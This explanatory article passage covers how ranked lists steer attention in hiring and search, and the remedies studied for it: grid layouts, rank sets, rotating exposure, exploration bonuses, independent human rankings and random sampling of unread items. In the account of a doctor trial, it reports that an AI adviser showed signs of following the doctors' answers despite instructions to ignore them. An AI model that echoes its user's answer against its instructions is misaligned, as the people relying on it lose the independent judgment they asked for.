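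In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A ranking that determines whose application gets read looks similar. The ruling therefore weakens an argument an employer could make, that a person chose to stop after 20 applications and the ranker only set the reading order, as the date of arrival might have done. But the case was about credit, and a court might treat hiring differently.

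California's rules on automated decision-making come closest to answering the question. They cover hiring by businesses subject to the state's privacy law, and apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees that someone ranked 150th and never opens the application hasn't reviewed the other relevant information. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with this part.

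To use any of these laws, an applicant would first have to find out that nobody had read their application, but a standard rejection letter looks the same whether the employer read the application carefully or never opened it.

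## What makes people look further down, and does it improve decisions?

Lower-ranked options get more attention if people read more of the list, or if the ranker sometimes moves those options up. Neither guarantees better choices. People who got reversed search results read more but still chose worse pages, and a ranker that rotates every option through the top will sometimes put weaker options there. The clearest evidence of people making better use of a badly ordered page comes from a small experiment with a grid layout. Most of the evidence for other remedies comes from simulations or old records.

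### A grid in place of a list

In *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, Kammerer and Gerjets (2014) asked 80 German students to compare two treatments for Bechterew's disease, a chronic inflammation of the spine, on behalf of an imaginary friend. For each treatment, the students had four minutes with a page of nine search results linking to official bodies, medical magazines, companies and forums. Another group of students had already ranked the results by how trustworthy they looked.

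Half of the students saw the results in an ordinary list and half in three rows of three. In each layout, the most trustworthy results came first for 20 students and last for the other 20. The table shows averages per page of results, except for the last row, which covers both treatments.

| | List, best first | List, best last | Grid, best first | Grid, best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results looked at before the first click | 2.85 | 5.33 | 4.48 | 5.45 |
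| Three most trustworthy results: number opened | 2.53 | 1.53 | 2.35 | 2.28 |
| Three least trustworthy results: number opened | 0.93 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Time on the three most trustworthy pages | 130 s | 89 s | 124 s | 113 s |
| Arguments listed afterwards from the most trustworthy pages | 5.85 | 4.00 | 5.55 | 5.40 |

Putting the best sources last reduced the number of arguments people took from them by about a third in the list, but made no detectable difference in the grid. The grid has no obvious reading order, and most students who used it followed neither the rows nor the columns closely. They probably relied more on the names of the sources.

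The grid therefore improved what people read when the order was bad, but it took away the help that a good order gives. When the best sources came first, students with the grid looked at more results before clicking and listed slightly fewer arguments from those sources than students with the list. The average loss was 0.30 arguments, compared with a gain of 1.40 when the order was worst. If these averages were accurate and these were the only two orders, the grid would be the better choice only when the worst order turned up in more than about 18% of searches. That figure is very rough because each group had only 20 students.

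Kammerer and Gerjets expect a grid to help less if users know that it is sorted row by row, or if it has so many rows that people concentrate on the top ones. They recommend not telling users about the order. That would be awkward in hiring, where recruiters need to know how the software ranked people so they can question the ranking. A grid might help with nine candidates on one screen, as showing full profiles instead of collapsed ones did in the shortlisting experiment, but it is unlikely to help an applicant ranked 200th.

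### Showing how uncertain a rank is

Neither numbered lists nor percentile labels show which ranks were close calls. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) propose replacing each candidate's single rank with a rank set, which lists the ranks the candidate might get and the probability of each.

To calculate it, they hide random parts of a candidate's profile, have the ranker score what remains, and repeat this many times. This gives each candidate a range of scores. They then draw one score per candidate at random, sort the candidates by score, and repeat this to count how often each candidate lands at each rank.

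Suppose the ranker gives three candidates, A, B and C, scores of 80, 76 and 75. Hiding parts of the profile barely changes the scores of A and B, but C gets 90 half the time and 60 the other half. Half the draws produce the order C, A, B, and the other half A, B, C.

| Candidate | Usual rank | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |
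| B | 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 |

The usual list puts C last, but sorting by average rank moves C above B. The probabilities also show that C could be the best or the worst of the three, which is a good reason to open C's application.

Nair and colleagues built a prototype that sorts candidates by average rank and lists separately, in a second table, those with the least predictable ranks. The prototype measures unpredictability by entropy, which is high when many ranks are about equally likely but ignores how far apart they are. All three candidates in the example have the same entropy because each has two equally likely ranks. Variance, which the researchers also calculate, would single out C.

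They tested the method on real job adverts and anonymised profiles from a hiring platform, assuming 1,000 candidates per job and a recruiter who sees 50. For the median job, the reported similarity implies that the usual ranking and the new one had only about 13 of those 50 candidates in common, and for one job they had none. This doesn't show which 50 were better, since nobody knows the correct ranking.

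In a simulation where the correct ranking was known, sorting by average rank came closer to it than sorting by a single noisy score, as expected, since averaging cancels out random errors. It wouldn't cancel a consistent error, such as underrating everyone with a career break. Hiding parts of a profile measures how much the score depends on particular details, not how likely the ranker is to be wrong. For example, hiding a surgeon's medical degree may sharply lower the score without giving any reason to doubt the surgeon.

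The only test with users was a half-day focus group of 30 recruiters, human resources specialists and policy makers. They were receptive to the idea, but said recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. One pointed out that a separate table of uncertain candidates could make the uncertainty look like a fault in the candidates rather than in the software. The researchers haven't yet tested whether rank sets lead recruiters to open more applications or choose better people.

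### Taking turns at the top

If people are only going to read the first few places, a platform can vary who gets them. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose rotating positions so that, over many rankings, everyone has the same ratio of

total attention received ÷ total relevance

The program keeps running totals of the attention each ranked person has received and of their relevance scores. With each new search, it moves up people who have received less attention than their scores justify, but limits how much the quality of that ranking can fall.

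If each searcher looks only at the top applicant, always sorting the six applicants with relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.75 by score gives the first one all the attention. With rotation, the first applicant is on top in 17.2% of searches and the sixth in 16.1%, while the chance that the top applicant suits the searcher falls only from 80% to 77.5%. If there were two applicants, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the weaker one would be on top in 20% of searches and the chance would fall to 68%. So rotation does little harm when applicants are nearly equal, but much more when they differ a lot. In one of the researchers' simulations, where scores fell steeply down the list, requiring the top place to keep even half of its original quality ruled out any change.

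Biega and colleagues tested the method on invented scores and on records from websites, including Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, with review ratings as the measure of relevance. They assumed a curve for how attention falls with rank rather than measuring it. Later work on the same idea, such as *What's in a Query* (2025), also calculates attention from an assumed curve. These simulations show that rotation can even out exposure, but not whether people would choose better or worse from the rotated lists.

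Rotation also takes many searches. When only the top place counted and the program could reorder freely, measured unfairness came close to zero once per full cycle, or about every 1,728 rankings for Geneva's 1,728 listings. This is feasible for a website that shows the same workers to thousands of customers, but not for an employer who sorts the applicants for a single vacancy once. Because "relevance" is the ranker's own score, people whose score is too low also get fewer turns at the top.

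*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week live trial on a job-matching platform, which gave more exposure to users who seemed likely to leave. The trial estimated the effect on how many users left, but did not separately establish the crucial intermediate step of whether the favoured users got more effective exposure, more approaches from recruiters or more matches. According to the paper, some users with higher match scores may have got less exposure as a result.

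### A bonus for unfamiliar candidates

Rotation divides attention among candidates according to the ranker's existing estimates. An exploration bonus instead moves up candidates on whom the ranker has little data, so that it gets feedback on people nobody would otherwise examine.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built such a ranker for choosing whom to interview. It scores each applicant as

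predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × *B*

where *B* measures how unusual the applicant is compared with the people the ranker has learned from:

*B* = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x lists the applicant's features (such as education and work history), x̄ is the average applicant, and V adds up how much past interviewees differed from that average. V grows as the firm interviews more people, so *B* shrinks.

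Suppose a typical applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and a *B* of 2 points, for a score of 23.9. An applicant with a rare degree has a predicted chance of 16% and a *B* of 5 points, for a score of 25.8, and gets the interview. Once the firm has interviewed about four times as many people like the second applicant, *B* halves, and the score falls to 20.9 if the predicted chance is still 16%. The next applicant like this gets an interview only if the earlier ones did well enough to raise the prediction.

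The researchers applied this to past applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. They compared the recruiters' real choices with those of two algorithms, one that used only the prediction and one that added the bonus. Each selected the same number of people from about 40,000 applicants.

| | Recruiters | Prediction only | Prediction plus bonus |
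|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees hired (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. The bonus was based on every feature, not just race. A version without data on race or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

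The large improvement over the recruiters came from the prediction, not the bonus. Adding the bonus reduced the estimated number of hires by about five per 100 interviews, though it greatly widened the range of people selected. The benefit of learning should come later. Li and colleagues' evidence for this is a simulation in which applicants' prospects changed over time and the algorithms that explored learned about the changes more effectively.

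The 27% and 32% are also estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms selected. The researchers inferred those people's chances from similar applicants the company did interview. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters could spot good applicants by something missing from the data, but the recruiters don't seem to have done this. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters chose did no better than those lenient recruiters chose.

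A comparison among people the company interviewed supports the same conclusion. The company had hired 16.6% of those ranked in the top half only by the algorithm with the bonus, compared with 6.3% of those ranked there only by a model of the recruiters' preferences.

Being hired depends on managers' opinions and on whether the applicant accepts, so it isn't proof of good work. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the data used to build the algorithms had performance ratings. The study also assumes that the company interviews everyone the algorithm selects. A recruiter who merely sees an unfamiliar candidate near the top of a list might still pass them over, as participants in the shortlisting experiment often did with recent migrants.

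### Adding a second ordering

A person who ranks the options independently can correct some of the algorithm's mistakes, as long as the two tend to make different ones. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that shortlists a few options and a person who picks one of them. Both rank all the options imperfectly, with small errors more likely than large ones.

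The table shows one setting of their model, with three candidates, a shortlist of two, and a person and an algorithm that are equally accurate.

| Who decides | Chance of picking the best candidate |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone, or the person alone | 66.5% |
| The algorithm shortlists two, and the person picks by their own ordering | 69.3% |
| The same, but the person takes the algorithm's order as the truth | 55.2% |

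The person and the algorithm do better together when their rankings are independent, because the algorithm sometimes removes a weaker candidate the person would have chosen, and the person sometimes corrects the order of the two left. Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two always brings some gain when the two rankings are independent and equally accurate.

They also prove that if the person fully adopts the algorithm's order, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone. This is partly because the person in their model ignores their own knowledge but still makes random errors in following the order. Someone who copied the algorithm's top choice exactly would do as well as the algorithm. Real recruiters probably adopt the order only partly, and in simulations with five options, the pair still gained if the algorithm's influence was weak or the shortlist was short.

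A person and an algorithm together can more easily outperform either one alone when the person is more accurate than the algorithm, because the person makes the final choice. In a summary of the paper, Donahue (2023) warns that algorithms already outperform people in many current uses, so outperforming both will probably be very hard.

Medicine provides some evidence from real experts. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a computer to merge ranked lists of diagnoses from doctors and five language models for 2,133 written cases. A diagnosis scored 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on, with more weight given to more accurate sources. For example, a doctor might list pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a model lists the clot first and heart failure second. With equal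 weights, the clot wins with 1.5 points, against 1 for pneumonia and 0.5 for heart failure.

Groups that combined doctors and models did better than doctors or models alone. The models' lists left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, but an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models included GPT-4 and are now several generations old. Adding a doctor helped the weakest models most, so it would presumably help today's models less.

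*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, as the theory implies they should. In this randomised trial of 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult cases and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group that used it.

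The trial doesn't refute the theory, because relying on an adviser that is more accurate than you should help. Also, the AI's analysis was meant to be independent, but when doctors answered first, it showed signs of following their answers, despite instructions to ignore them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that hiding the algorithm's answer always improves decisions.

An employer could try this by showing a recruiter the shortlisted candidates in random order without scores, asking the recruiter to rank them, and only then combining that ranking with the algorithm's. The recruiter would probably spread attention more evenly across the shortlist, but would have to read every application on it. This would not help applicants whom the algorithm had left off the shortlist.

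### Sampling what nobody read

People using these methods still don't know how much they missed by stopping. In legal disputes, where one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a huge collection, lawyers often estimate this. Software ranks the documents, and the lawyers read down the list until relevant ones become rare. They then read a random sample of the rest, which they call an elusion test. Researchers screening studies for systematic medical reviews, which aim to find all the trials on a question, can do the same with a ranked list of titles and abstracts.

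Suppose 20,000 documents remain unread, and a random sample of 500 of them contains 3 relevant ones. That rate of 0.6% suggests that about 120 of the unread documents are relevant. But with only three relevant documents in the sample, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 1.74%, or from 25 to about 350 documents.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers have already found. If they have found 1,080, that is an estimated 90% of the total, with a range of about 76% to 98%. A sample with no relevant documents wouldn't prove that there were none, since the interval would still extend to about 150. A sample of 2,000 with 12 relevant documents would give the same estimate of 120 but narrow the range to about 60 to 210.

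Sampling directs very little attention to the bottom of the list. In the first example, it leaves 97.5% of the unread documents unread. It is useful for deciding whether to read on or improve the ranker, and it can detect mistakes that the ranker makes with high confidence.

A single job vacancy usually has too few applicants for a precise estimate of how many good ones were missed. If a recruiter reads 20 of 200 applications, then samples 30 of the other 180 and finds 3 good ones, the estimate is 18 missed, with a range from about 4 to 48. An employer with 100 such vacancies could instead sample five unread applications from each. At a minute per application, reading these 500 would take a little over eight hours, compared with 300 hours for all 18,000 unread applications. This would estimate the ranker's average performance across the vacancies, but not its performance on any one of them.

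The employer would have to sample at random from everyone below the cut-off, rather than take the next five people. Recruiters would need to judge those applications by the same standard as the top ones, preferably with the two groups mixed together and the ranks hidden. The employer would also need to decide what counts as a miss. Unlike a lawyer, who may have to find nearly every relevant document, an employer with one job to fill doesn't need every suitable applicant, so it is more useful to count the sampled applicants who would have displaced someone on the shortlist.

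Even then, the sample would show only which applicants recruiters would have liked. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences among interviewees were almost unrelated to who was eventually hired. To find out whether the ranker misses people who would get the job, an employer would also have to interview some low-ranked applicants, which takes far more time than reading their applications.
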